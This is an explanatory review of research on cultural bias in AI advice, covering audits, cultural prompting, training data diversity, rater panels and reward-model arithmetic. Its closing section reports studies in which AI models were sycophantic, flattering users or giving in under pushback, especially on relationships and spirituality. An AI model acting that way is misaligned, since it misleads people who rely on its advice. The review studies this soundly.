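In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put ten personal dilemmas, each ending with "What should I do?", to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one, a woman's husband and both their families expect her to give up her career now that she is married. Others involve an arranged marriage, an eldest child with a job offer abroad, and a family that objects to therapy.

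The US baseline used English and named no country. For each of nine other countries, the models received the dilemmas in three versions: in the local language, in the local language with a sentence such as "I am from India", and in English with the same sentence. Comparing the first two versions shows the effect of naming the country, and comparing the last two shows the effect of the language. With 30 answers for the United States and 90 for each of the other countries, the audit produced 840. (The abstract counts seven languages, but the results cover nine.)

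Two other AI models, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, scored each answer from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). Jeripity Venkata then subtracted a score for local values, based on how people in each country answered the World Values Survey, an academic survey of beliefs and values around the world. A positive gap means the advice was more individualist than the survey answers.

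The gap averaged +0.76 points, and was +1.85 for Nigeria and +0.82 for India. Japan was the only country with a negative gap (−0.43), which Jeripity Venkata took as a sign that the models rely on an outdated stereotype of Japan as a group-minded society. By topic, the gap was largest for women's careers (+1.85) and arranged marriage (+1.78), and slightly negative for challenging a manager (−0.26).

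### Why the survey comparison fails

The audit used a single survey question per dilemma to measure local values. That would be a crude measure even if the questions were well chosen, and four of the five seem to be the wrong ones.

| Audit's label | Question number | What the survey asks under that number |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Q71 | How much confidence people have in the government |
| Gender roles | Q75 | How much confidence they have in universities |
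| Divorce | Q45 | Whether greater respect for authority would be good or bad |
| Obedience | Q31 | Whether men make better business executives than women |
| Religion | Q6 | How important religion is in their lives |

This would be harmless if Jeripity Venkata had only written down the wrong numbers. For the "divorce" question, however, the survey's own data show that the audit used the answers about respect for authority. In that question, 1 means that greater respect would be a good thing and 3 means a bad thing. The average answer was 1.100 in the World Values Survey data for Nigeria, 1.564 in its US data and 2.794 in its Japanese data. If Nigeria's average becomes 1 and Japan's becomes 5, the US score is

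1 + 4 × (1.564 − 1.100) / (2.794 − 1.100) = 2.10

The audit reports exactly these three scores, 1.00, 5.00 and 2.10, for attitudes to divorce. So the score that seems to show Japanese acceptance of divorce actually reflects a different question, on which 80.6% of Japanese respondents said greater respect for authority would be a bad thing.

A second problem is that the scores for "divorce" and "authority" are scaled between the lowest and highest of the ten countries' averages, although Jeripity Venkata describes them as running between the ends of the survey's answer scale. Mexico, for example, gets the maximum of 5.00 for "authority", but its average answer in the World Values Survey was 3.32 on a scale that goes up to 4. A country's score on these two questions therefore depends on which other countries are in the study. Even with the right questions and the full scale, the subtraction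 would be doubtful, because a 4 for how people feel about religion has no fixed relation to a 4 for advice about missing a religious festival.

The results for Nigeria show how much the survey scores affect the gap. Nigeria's prompts were all in English, so the version that named no country was identical to the US baseline, and the models could not have known which country the user was in. The AI judges scored the advice almost identically, at 4.17 for Nigeria and 4.23 for the United States, yet the published figures imply a gap of about 2.1 points for Nigeria and 0.65 for the United States. The same figures imply gaps of about 1.2 points for both Russia and China, so India's gap was not the second largest, although the audit suggests it was.

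### What survives

The judges' scores for the advice don't depend on the survey. These are the averages for the prompts in each country's own language, across all three models:

| Country | No country named | Country named |
|---|---|---|
| India | 3.15 | 2.93 |
| Japan | 3.90 | 3.63 |
| China | 3.95 | 3.50 |
| South Korea | 3.98 | 3.87 |
| Russia | 4.02 | 4.00 |
| Mexico | 4.05 | 3.52 |
| Brazil | 4.10 | 4.27 |
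| Germany | 4.10 | 4.15 |
| Nigeria (in English) | 4.17 | 3.77 |

Almost all of these scores are above the midpoint of 3, so the advice leaned towards individualism nearly everywhere, including Japan. The claim that the models treat Japanese people as more collectivist than they are is unsupported, because it depends on the faulty survey scores. Naming the country made the advice more collectivist for seven of the nine countries, by up to half a point.

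Language had a smaller and less consistent effect. When the prompt named the country, Claude's advice was 0.14 points more collectivist in the local language than in English, while Gemini's was 0.14 points more individualist. GPT-5.4's advice did not differ reliably between the local language and English.

These results depend on the AI judges, whose scores agreed only moderately (r = 0.575). The scores may also all reflect a Western idea of balanced advice, in which case the true midpoint could be elsewhere. The judges had each user's country, which might have influenced their scores, but the nearly equal scores for Nigeria and the United States suggest that this mattered little. Comparing the two columns for the same country avoids most of these problems, so the effect of naming the country is better supported than the overall lean towards individualism. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have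 all released newer models since the audit, which may behave differently.

Individualist advice can also be what the user wants. In most of the dilemmas, the writer's own wishes conflict with what other people expect. The married woman says she does not want to give up her career. The person whose family objects to therapy says they need help, and a doctor has recommended it. An adviser who went by what the writer wants on reflection would often side with the individual in these cases, whatever the local custom. A fairer test would also include a woman who wants to stop working even though her family needs her income, or a son who wants to stay near his parents even though they are urging him to leave.

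### Describing a culture and advising its members

A model can also be wrong about what people in a country value. *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (Zewail et al., 2026) tested this by comparing models' estimates for 48 countries with survey answers from 90,802 people. According to *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026), the researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o how the average person in each country would answer questions about care, equality, fair reward, loyalty, authority and purity. They repeated each question ten times and ran similar tests on Llama models and Gemini Pro.

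The models overestimated the moral concerns of people in Western countries such as the United States and Australia, and underestimated those of people in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. The errors were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. The researchers surveyed 4,666 people in nine non-English-speaking countries and prompted the models in the local languages, but the models still underestimated people's moral concerns. The same pattern appeared in a test based on a different theory of morality, with data from 63 countries.

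The main survey was online, so its participants may be better educated and more connected to the rest of the world than other people in their countries. The GPT models are also several generations old. *EvalMORAAL* (Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri, 2025) tested 20 models against World Values Survey answers from 55 countries and found a correlation of about 0.90 for the best ones. This is encouraging but doesn't contradict the other study, because a correlation ignores constant errors. A model that rated every country one point too low would still have a perfect correlation.

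A model can describe a culture accurately and still advise its members badly, or describe it wrongly and advise them well. It may correctly report that most people in a user's country disapprove of divorce, yet tell everyone in an unhappy marriage to leave. A model with no information about the country may still give good advice because it prompts the user to say what she wants and what would happen if she left. Researchers can check a description against a survey of the country, but to check advice they need to know about the person who asked for it.

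Zewail and colleagues tested models' descriptions, not their advice. According to UMass Amherst's *Aliah Zewail Leads New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, Zewail mainly warns social scientists who might use models in place of human participants. The results matter for advice in one situation, when a model identifies the user's country and adjusts its advice to fit its assumptions about people there.

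### Does naming the user's culture help?

The simplest way to move a model away from a Western default is to tell it the user's country or culture, which researchers call cultural prompting. Tao and colleagues were studying it by 2024. Later tests have mostly measured how closely models' answers to questions about values match a country's survey results, and these tests show partial improvement.

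*Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) found that models had a single Western-leaning profile by default and moved towards a country's own profile when the prompt named it, though some models still matched some countries poorly. In *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025), cultural prompting brought seven of eight models closer overall to the six countries tested, but two models seem to have moved too far, and the United States was still the best match. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) found that cultural prompts for the United States and China reduced the total distance from those countries' values by 18.7% when written in English but only 4.9% when written in Chinese.

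A model that answers a questionnaire like a local person may not give advice like one. Won and Hu (2026) tested advice directly in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, using eight models and 600 questions from an online forum about problems with friends, family, partners and colleagues. They compared two ways of getting advice suited to, for example, Korean speakers. In one, the model received the question in Korean and answered in Korean, and the researchers translated the reply. In the other, the model answered in English as "a native speaker" of Korean.

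Across 12 languages, the models' replies as imagined native speakers contained more friendly and positive words, but were less concrete and focused less on feelings and relationships. When the models had to pick a course of action, they chose confrontation more often in these roles, and indirect approaches such as mediation or compromise less often. In one example, a user's boyfriend responds to every complaint with "I didn't mean to". When GPT-5.5 wrote in Korean, it suggested telling him that the feedback was meant to help the relationship. When it wrote in English as a native Korean speaker, it suggested demanding that he take responsibility and stop defending himself.

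The two methods aren't interchangeable, and Won and Hu's results can't show which is better without a comparison to real speakers' responses. The confrontational reply doesn't match the common image of Korean speakers as indirect, so a model playing a member of a culture may produce neither an accurate portrait nor the expected stereotype.

There is little evidence from users. *From Chatbots to Confidants* (2026) surveyed 4,641 people about AI emotional support, but only in seven Western countries, and it measured use and attitudes such as trust. *Recentring young people in AI for mental health support* (Sangha, Partridge and Raeside, 2026) cites two studies that included people elsewhere. In one, Indian adolescents felt that existing chatbots lacked cultural relevance. In the other, chatbot users in India, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines and Thailand preferred solutions that promote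 family harmony, while British, Canadian and American users tended to be more direct. This suggests that some users notice a mismatch. To find out how common it is, researchers would need people in several countries to rate the same AI advice, ideally about their own problems.

### One default or many stereotypes

A model that gives everyone the same default advice ignores cultural differences, but adapting the advice to a user's country may impose a stereotype. Suppose 100 people in one country ask whether to move away from their parents, and 65 of them put family duty first while 35 put personal choice first. Advice that always favours personal choice suits 35 of them. Favouring duty because of the country they named would suit 65, but it would impose a stereotype on the other 35.

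Suppose instead that the model has an outdated picture of the country, and the true numbers are reversed. The default would have suited 65 people, and adapting to the country reduces this to 35. So adapting helps only if the model is right about the majority. Even then, it gives the wrong advice to everyone in the minority, who may have the most to lose. For example, a woman who wants to refuse an arranged marriage may turn to a chatbot because everyone she knows would tell her to accept, and a chatbot that adapts to the majority view could tell her the same.

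Japan illustrates this risk, although the audit's result for it is unreliable. A model that assumed Japanese users want more deference to authority would be wrong about most of them. Only 1.8% of Japanese respondents thought greater respect for authority would be a good thing, compared with 55.4% of Americans. When prompts in Japanese named the country, the models' advice became 0.27 points more collectivist. Neither this shift nor the survey result shows what an individual Japanese user wants from her parents or her marriage.

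*CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues, 2026) tested both sides of the trade-off with health advice, using 60 simulated users with Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Maori, Nepali or Vietnamese backgrounds. Each user accepted some of their culture's values and rejected others, so one user might defer to elders on medical decisions while another with the same background did not. The models received earlier conversations that hinted at these preferences and then answered 52 health questions for each user. Another AI checked the answers against a list of ways to accommodate each preference.

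The table shows the share of items on these lists that the models met, first when they had only the conversations and then when they were told explicitly which norms the user followed or rejected. It leaves out a fifth model, which often gave no answer.

| Model | Norms the user follows: hinted | Norms the user follows: stated | Norms the user rejects: hinted | Norms the user rejects: stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
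| GPT-5.2 | 6.5% | 22.2% | 51.7% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9% | 26.7% | 45.3% | 39.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.4% | 23.7% | 46.0% | 27.7% |
| Llama 90B | 2.6% | 14.5% | 37.9% | 25.5% |

The models did much better for norms that users rejected than for norms they followed, but most of this difference did not come from adapting to the user. GPT-5.2's default advice happened to suit people who had moved away from their culture's traditions. With no information about the user, it met 47.3% of the items for rejected norms and only 3.5% of the items for followed norms.

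Stating the norms improved the advice when users followed them and worsened it when users rejected them, although GPT-5.2's advice hardly changed in the second case. Perhaps a model given a culture's norms applies them even to users who have said they reject them. If so, naming a culture could replace one bias with another.

The exact percentages deserve less weight than these changes. GPT-5.2 helped generate the conversations, wrote the checklists and scored the answers, and was also one of the models tested. Its scoring agreed with two human annotators on 64% and 62% of responses, while the humans agreed with each other on 74%. The checklists are also demanding, since a reply about a rash can be good without mentioning the user's elders. And a reply that ignores a norm may automatically satisfy someone who rejects it.

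### Asking users and training on social norms

A chatbot can avoid guessing from a user's nationality by asking about their circumstances, as a human adviser should in the case of the arranged marriage. But some users will want an immediate answer, and others may not want to reveal family matters to a company. The chatbot's questions can also reflect a stereotype, for instance if it asks about parental approval only when the user is Indian.

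Asking users questions also helps only if the model uses the answers well. In Varadarajan and colleagues' results, even models given an explicit list of the user's preferences met at most about a quarter of the items for norms the user followed. A natural conversation might work better than a list, since it can bring out why a preference matters. Researchers could test this by having users rate advice given with and without such questions.

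Developers can also train models to recognise which norms apply in a situation. In *CRISP*, Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026) used AI models to turn 1,636 norms from existing datasets into 4,192 questions about social situations in 19 cultures. Each question had to contain enough clues for a model to work out the norm, but could not state it. The system revised or eventually discarded questions that gave the norm away or were too vague.

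Several models then answered the questions, and an AI evaluator that could see the relevant norm scored the answers. Yuan and colleagues used these scores to train a reward model, a system that rates answers so that another model can learn to produce better ones. It learned from pairs of answers to the same question. If it rates two answers r₁ and r₂, it estimates the chance that the first is more appropriate as

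1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Training with this reward model raised the cultural appropriateness score of Qwen3-4B, a small language model, from 3.27 to 3.69 on a five-point scale. Adding a reward for basing the answer on the relevant norm raised the score to 3.86. On a separate test, training with both rewards improved Qwen3-4B from 56.2 to 60.3 points but slightly worsened the larger Qwen3-8B, from 60.1 to 58.8. The AI evaluator agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other, so the gains on the first test are probably not just a result of how the AI scored the answers.

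CRISP seems better suited to correcting a Western default than to avoiding stereotypes. Its evaluator rewards answers that fit the recorded norm, so training does little to teach a model to recognize when a particular user rejects that norm. Yuan and colleagues' method could include such users if some training situations contained clues that a person departs from local custom and the evaluator gave higher scores to answers that respected this. Varadarajan and colleagues' simulated users could then help test whether the model had learned to distinguish these users from those who follow local custom.

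## Does more diverse training data reduce the bias?

More diverse training data can make a system much more accurate for people who were underrepresented in its original data. It does little to correct a bias present in all the labels, and it can leave amplification unchanged. "Diverse" can also refer to several changes to the data that solve different problems.

### Four ways to diversify data

A company that wants to improve a system that gives advice on back pain could make any of these changes without making the others.

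| Change to the data | Example | Problem it could solve |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling groups in proportion | People over 70 make up 15% of users, so the company makes them 15% of the training cases | The data give a false picture of who the users are |
| Adding cases from under-represented groups | The company collects extra cases until 30% come from people over 70 | The system has seen too few older people to learn how serious conditions appear in them |
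| Adding languages | The company adds medical texts and patients' questions in Thai and Hindi | The system lacks facts and customs that English texts rarely mention |
| Using more kinds of raters | People of different ages, countries and religions judge the advice | One group's idea of good advice decides what everyone gets |

A proportional sample can still include very few people from a small group. If 1% of users have a rare spinal condition, a sample of 1,000 users contains about ten people with it.

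### Why more cases eventually stop helping

In the earlier example of the nurses' labels, 50 of 100 patients needed a doctor but the nurses marked only 46. Suppose a system has to learn from such labels how many women over 70 with back pain need a doctor, and that the true share is again 50%. Its estimate can be wrong because it happened to see an unusual set of women, which is sampling error, or because the nurses lean towards "no". With n labelled cases, the typical error is

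√(p(1 − p)/n + b²)

Here p is the share the nurses mark as needing a doctor (0.46) and b is the size of their bias (0.04).

| Labelled cases | Sampling error (points) | Nurses' bias (points) | Typical total error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10.0 | 4 | 10.7 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 4 | 6.4 |
| 400 | 2.5 | 4 | 4.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 4 | 4.0 |

The first 75 extra cases reduce the error by more than 4 points, and the last 9,600 reduce it by less than one. No number of cases brings it below 4 points. If the same nurses label the test cases, the company may not notice, because the measured error will keep falling towards zero.

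Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, propose a more general formula for how a model's error on one group depends on the data:

error ≈ σ²/n₁^p + τ²/n^q + δ

In this formula, n₁ is the number of cases from the group, n is the number from all groups together, and δ is an error that remains however much data there is. The other quantities depend on the task, and p (a different quantity from the p above) describes how quickly the error falls as cases from the group are added. The researchers fitted the formula to five datasets. In one, a model had to decide whether the animal or vehicle in a picture travels by air or by land. For animals, p was 0.47 and pictures of vehicles hardly helped, so halving the error would take more than four times as many animal pictures. For photographs of skin lesions from people aged 55 or over, p was 0.20, and halving the error would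 take 32 times as many. These multiples are rough, since quite different values can fit the same results.

The formula doesn't capture the nurses' bias, even in δ, because it measures error against the labels and assumes they are valid for every group. Rolf and colleagues acknowledge that when a system fails because it measures the wrong thing, more thorough data collection is unlikely to be enough. For example, more bills from Black patients would not have fixed the algorithm that used cost to represent medical need.

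The formula also shows that proportional sampling isn't always best, even for a developer who cares only about average accuracy. If groups differ only in size, each group's ideal share of the training data is proportional to its share of the population raised to the power 1/(p + 1). With p at 0.5, a group that makes up 10% of the population should supply about 19% of the training cases, because an extra case improves accuracy more for a group with few cases in the data.

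Including a reasonable minimum of each group seems to matter more than its exact share. In the air-or-land task, average error rose sharply only when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the training pictures. Calculating the ideal share in advance is difficult. Rolf and colleagues tried this with book reviews, using a pilot sample of 5,000 to plan a larger dataset. On average, the planned mix gave the lowest error for whichever genre had the higher error. But for a dataset of 40,000 reviews, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost nothing to 82% across ten trials.

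### When extra cases help a group

Face analysis is the best-known success. In May 2017, the Gender Shades audit tested commercial programs that classify faces as male or female and found that they did worst on darker-skinned women. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) reports that all three companies named in the audit released new versions within seven months of its publication, and that a new test in August 2018 found much smaller gaps between the groups with the highest and lowest error rates.

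| Company | Gap in May 2017 (points) | Gap in August 2018 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 33.7 | 3.6 |

Error rates for darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points, and overall accuracy also improved. IBM and Microsoft both stressed the importance of training data in their announcements. But the companies didn't publish exactly what they changed, so better algorithms may explain part of the improvement. The task was also well suited to extra data, because the main problem was probably a shortage of examples rather than biased labels.

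Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, ran a more controlled test. They fine-tuned each model on 11 equal-sized versions of the same dataset, raising one group's share from 0% to 100%. The datasets were pictures of digits, chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions and online comments. The chest X-ray model was equally accurate for older patients whether its fine-tuning data contained only older patients or none. The skin lesion model, however, was almost 10% less accurate on pictures from one source when its fine-tuning data contained none from that source.

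Groups are usually given more data because they are rare in the training data or because the model does poorly on them, but neither reason predicted which groups would benefit. Some of these groups gained almost nothing from a larger share. A better predictor was how differently the model represented people from two groups who had the same correct answer. With the digits, for example, a model that has to tell odd numbers from even ones can ignore colour, so it can learn about green digits from red ones. But training only on digits below five doesn't prepare it for higher ones.

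Alloula and colleagues also proved a limit on how much the mix of training data can matter. The limit depends on ε, the distance between the model's representations of the two groups among cases with the same correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. If only the model's final layer changes, a new mix can alter a group's accuracy by at most 2ε plus the change in overall accuracy. For example, if ε is 0.01 and overall accuracy changes by half a percentage point, the limit is 2.5 percentage points.

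This measure can help developers decide what data to collect. For two large radiology models, balancing the data by gender or race made little difference, but balancing it by the angle of the X-ray or the type of procedure raised accuracy by two or three points. In most of these experiments, the models had already seen both groups before fine-tuning, which might explain why some groups needed no more data. But the pattern was the same, and the effects larger, when the researchers trained models from scratch. A more serious limit is that the researchers measured accuracy against the existing labels. If doctors had missed the same disease more often in women, balancing the data by gender could appear unnecessary even if the model kept missing those cases.

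### Why balanced data can still produce amplification

*Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) tested whether collecting equal numbers of men and women for each label stops a model from exaggerating a stereotype. The models it tested recognise objects and actions in photographs of people, and did not have to identify anyone's gender. The researchers trained a second program to guess gender from the list of objects or actions, a task where random guessing would be right 50% of the time. They measured amplification as how much more often this program guessed correctly from the model's output than from correct labels altered at random to be as inaccurate as the model.

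| | Objects, original data | Objects, balanced data | Actions, original data | Actions, balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training pictures | 22,826 | 6,156 | 24,301 | 14,684 |
| Gender guessed from correct labels | 67.7% | 53.2% | 68.3% | 54.0% |
| Gender guessed from the model's output | 70.5% | 63.2% | 76.9% | 74.8% |
| Gender guessed from altered labels | 60.5% | 52.9% | 56.5% | 53.2% |
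| Amplification (points) | 9.9 | 10.4 | 20.5 | 21.6 |

Balancing removed nearly all the information about gender from the labels, and the object model's output revealed less about gender than before. But the baseline fell by about as much, so amplification hardly changed. The action model's output still revealed almost as much about gender as it had before balancing.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the models relied on unlabelled things in the pictures. Suppose a dataset shows equal numbers of men and women cooking, and children often appear in the cooking pictures. The model may learn to treat a child as a sign of cooking. If children appear with women more often in the dataset as a whole, the model will predict "cooking" too often for women. A hiring tool could do something similar with career breaks or hobbies, even if its training data contained equal numbers of suitable men and women.

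The researchers balanced the data by discarding pictures, including almost three quarters of those in the object dataset, which also made the models less accurate. Collecting new pictures might have worked better. Changing the training method was more effective. When they penalised the model for internal representations that revealed gender, amplification fell from 9.9 to 4.6 points for objects and from 20.5 to 6.6 for actions, with only a small loss of accuracy. Amplification was lowest, at 2.5 and 4.6 points, when they also balanced the data, but those models were considerably less accurate. Balancing may therefore be useful alongside other methods even if it achieves little by itself.

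### What more languages add

Text in another language could teach a model local facts and values, though the evidence is stronger for facts. For *MSQA*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) had native speakers write 1,064 questions in 11 languages about local history, customs, beliefs and expressions, each with one short, checkable answer. The researchers found direct evidence in English for only 43 of 913 non-English questions. A model that learned mainly from English would have had little chance to learn the other answers.

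The best of 21 recent models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 68.7 out of 100, and 15 scored below 50. A model's score could also vary greatly between languages. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 68.9 in French but 11.3 in Chinese. Caution may explain part of this gap, because the score penalises models for not answering and this model gave no definite answer to 39% of the questions overall. Searching the web raised two models' scores by four or five points but did not raise a third model's score.

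A small comparison suggests that local text helps. CroissantLLM, a model that specialises in French, scored the equivalent of 11 correct answers out of 84 on the French questions, compared with 3 for a general multilingual model of the same size. The models also differ in other ways, so this is only a hint. *CultureScope* (2025) similarly found that models needed cultural knowledge as well as the language for Spanish and Chinese culture, and that longer reasoning didn't reliably make up for missing knowledge.

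Such facts can help a chatbot judge the consequences of its advice, such as what a woman may lose by refusing an arranged marriage, but they don't show what she wants.

For values, the results are mixed. Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models*, compared models with answers to the World Values Survey from 55 countries and a Pew survey from 39. For most models, they measured whether the model found it more likely that a sentence would call a behaviour, such as divorce, right or wrong in a given country. These are some of the correlations with the surveys:

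| Model | Type | World Values Survey | Pew survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, smallest version | Mainly one language | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Qwen, 0.5 billion parameters | Multilingual | −0.41 | 0.03 |
| Qwen, 72 billion parameters | Multilingual | −0.08 | −0.06 |
| BloomZ | Multilingual | No result | 0.44 |
| Gemma, 9 billion parameters | Instruction-tuned | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | Instruction-tuned | 0.04 | −0.04 |
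| GPT-4o | Instruction-tuned | 0.50 | 0.62 |

Training in several languages did not reliably bring models closer to the surveys. Several of the best results came from instruction-tuned models, which developers train further to follow requests, but instruction tuning didn't help every model. The comparison can't isolate the effect of either kind of training, because the models also differ in size, age and data. The researchers also used a different method for GPT-4o, asking it for ratings directly.

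Comparing models from the same company removes some of these differences. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) asked three Google and three OpenAI models, in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese, to imagine surveying ten random people about various topics. They then compared the share of imagined people in favour with real survey results. Among the Google models, those with better language skills also matched local values better in all four languages. Among the OpenAI models, this pattern was clear only in English and was reversed in Dutch. With only three models from each company, these trends are uncertain. When answering in Dutch, five of the six models were closer to American values than to Dutch ones, while in Portuguese none leaned towards American values.

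Larger models aren't reliably better either. In *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Münker (2025) gave models a moral questionnaire and asked them to answer as people from 19 cultures. The smaller Qwen model came closer to real people's answers than the larger one, with an average difference of 0.82 versus 1.14. For Mistral, the larger model was much closer, at 1.04 versus 3.49. One of the published differences is larger than the questionnaire's five-point scale allows, so the units are unclear and these figures are useful only for ranking the models.

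Aksoy (2024), in *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, used the same questionnaire in eight languages and found that some models adapted to the language while others had biases that seemed to reflect their training data. These studies of values show that fluency and size are poor guides to how well a model reflects local values. But none of them trained the same model with and without additional languages, so they don't show how much deliberately adding a large amount of local text would help.

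### More kinds of raters, but one score

Changing who rates a chatbot's answers is a more direct way to change the values behind its advice. Rystrøm and colleagues note that companies typically employ American crowd workers as raters. In a common form of preference training, raters choose between pairs of answers, and developers use those choices to train a reward model like CRISP's, which gives each answer a single score.

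If 65 of 100 raters prefer an answer that tells the 24-year-old to turn down the job in a distant city, as her parents want, and 35 prefer one that tells her to take it, the reward model matches these raters under CRISP's formula when the gap d between the two scores is ln(65/35), or about 0.62. The minority still affects the size of the gap, which would be larger if more raters had sided with the majority.

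The next step is to train the chatbot on these scores, which can erase the minority's view. A chatbot that simply maximises its score will tell everyone in her position to stay. Developers often prevent this by penalising the chatbot for moving too far from its original behaviour. If the chatbot began equally likely to give either answer, full training with a penalty of strength β makes the odds of "stay" e^(d/β) to 1. With β at 1, it says "stay" 65% of the time, matching the share of raters who preferred that answer. With β at 0.1, the odds are almost 500 to 1, so it rarely gives the answer that the other 35% preferred.

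A more diverse panel can therefore change which group's preference the chatbot follows, without making it reflect the other groups' preferences. If 70% of the company's original raters had preferred "go", the chatbot would have told nearly everyone to go, whereas with the new panel it would tell nearly everyone to stay. Even a chatbot that matched the raters' proportions would give the two answers at random, regardless of what this woman wants.

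Averaging is less of a problem when there is a correct answer. If some raters are too quick to send people with back pain to a doctor and others are too slow, their errors partly cancel out, and a broader panel may be more accurate. Disagreement about the job offer doesn't come from errors like these. To preserve that disagreement, developers need to record which raters preferred which answer, and why, so that the score can depend on the user's aims. They could also reward replies that ask about those aims first.

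PRISM, a 2024 dataset cited by Rystrøm and colleagues, records preferences about chatbot conversations from a diverse group of participants, though most of it is in English. But diverse raters can express different values only if the answers they compare differ in those values. Suppose 95% of a chatbot's answers tell people to put their own wishes first, and the rest tell them to put family first. If raters compare two answers chosen at random, both will favor personal wishes in about 90% of pairs. In those pairs, a rater who puts family first can only pick the clearer or kinder version. Raters could choose between family and personal wishes in only about 95 of every 1,000 comparisons. Hiring more raters would not change that proportion, so developers would need to write or generate answers that take different positions.

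### When diverse data helps

Adding cases from a group makes a model more accurate for that group when the labels are sound and the model can't learn what it needs from cases outside the group. Before paying for a large collection, a developer can test this by training the model on, for example, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 cases from the group. More cases will probably help if the group's error is still falling steadily, but if it has levelled off, the money may be better spent on checking the labels.

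That check needs evidence from outside the original labelling process. In the back pain example, doctors could examine a random sample of 600 patients and estimate the share who need treatment with a standard error of about 2 points. This would probably be enough to reveal the nurses' 4-point bias, while another 600,000 cases labelled by the same nurses would not reveal it.

Adding languages is most promising when the missing knowledge is mainly in local sources and the developer tests the model with questions that local people wrote. Before broadening the panel of raters, the developer can compare how different groups judge the same pairs of answers. A broader panel will change little if the groups agree. If they disagree about values, it helps only when the system can give different advice to people who want different things.

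## Does building and testing across more areas of life reduce it?

Testing an AI system in more areas of life, or domains, often reveals biases that a narrower test would miss. It is much less clear that training a system in more domains makes it less biased in a new one. Some studies show that a bias reduced in one setting stays reduced in another, but there seems to be no direct test of this for advice.

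### Sycophancy in nine domains

Anthropic's study of about 38,000 conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance shows how much a bias can vary by topic. Health and wellness made up 27% of the conversations, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%. Most of the rest concerned personal development, legal questions, parenting, ethics or spirituality. An AI classifier looked for sycophancy by checking whether Claude pushed back, held its position when challenged, gave ideas only the praise they deserved and spoke frankly.

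The classifier found sycophancy in 9% of all conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. These figures imply that about a third of the sycophantic conversations were about relationships, and that the rate across the other eight domains was about 7%.

A developer who tested only health and careers would have covered more than half of the conversations but missed both problem areas, relationships and spirituality. Testing one of the nine domains, chosen at random, would miss both 78% of the time, and testing four would miss both 28% of the time.

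Anthropic suggests that Claude is less likely to stay neutral when users push back and when it is given only one side of a story. Users pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other domains. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. But the extra pushback can explain only a little of the gap in sycophancy between domains. If pushback also doubles the sycophancy rate within relationship conversations, reducing pushback to 15% would lower that rate only from 25% to about 24%. One-sided accounts, or something else about the subject, probably matter more.

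Anthropic was studying its own product and used a Claude model, Sonnet 4.5, as the classifier. Staff checked only a small subset of its classifications by hand. If the classifier applies the same standard for a balanced reply as the model it grades, it could miss sycophancy in every domain.

An independent test found a similar pattern in newer models. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) had an AI play a user who pressured eight models over five messages. The models gave in or flattered the user 57% of the time in scenarios about family, friends and social life, compared with 40% for health, finance and law and 30% for science and technology. These rates are far higher than Anthropic's because the researchers designed the scenarios to provoke sycophancy, so the ranking is more informative than the percentages. The rate for work scenarios was 56%, about the same as for intimate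 relationships, although careers did not stand out in Anthropic's data.

The length of the conversation also matters. In 94% of the failures, the sycophancy appeared after the model's first reply. A test that asked a model one question in each of 50 domains could therefore miss most of these failures.

### When a good result in one test misleads

Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, found that models could look fair in one task and biased in another. They first told four models to answer 1,800 multiple-choice questions as, for example, a woman, a Hispanic person or a refugee. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found a significant difference in accuracy in only two of 720 comparisons between such identities.

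The researchers then had users with these identities ask what salary to request for a job in Denver. This time, 111 of 400 comparisons (27.8%) showed a significant difference. The models tended to suggest lower salaries to women than to men, and to refugees than to expatriates. When the researchers combined the identities with the highest average suggestions into one persona and those with the lowest into another, the "male Asian expatriate" got significantly higher figures than the "female Hispanic refugee" in 35 of 40 comparisons.

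The tests differed in who had the identity as well as in subject. In the knowledge test the model took it on, while in the salary test the user had it. In a third test, the user had the identity and the model marked the user's answers to the knowledge questions. Wherever men's and women's marks differed significantly, the model had accepted more of the women's answers, including wrong ones. Someone who saw only this test might conclude that the models favoured women. All four models are now old, but the problem for testing remains, because a model can treat the same group generously in one task and badly in another.

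Standard bias tests may not predict behaviour in realistic tasks either. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) measured how strongly models linked occupations with men or women. The standard tests used short, artificial prompts, such as asking whether "she" in a sentence refers to a physician or a secretary. The realistic tasks were writing bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary product users and exercises for English learners.

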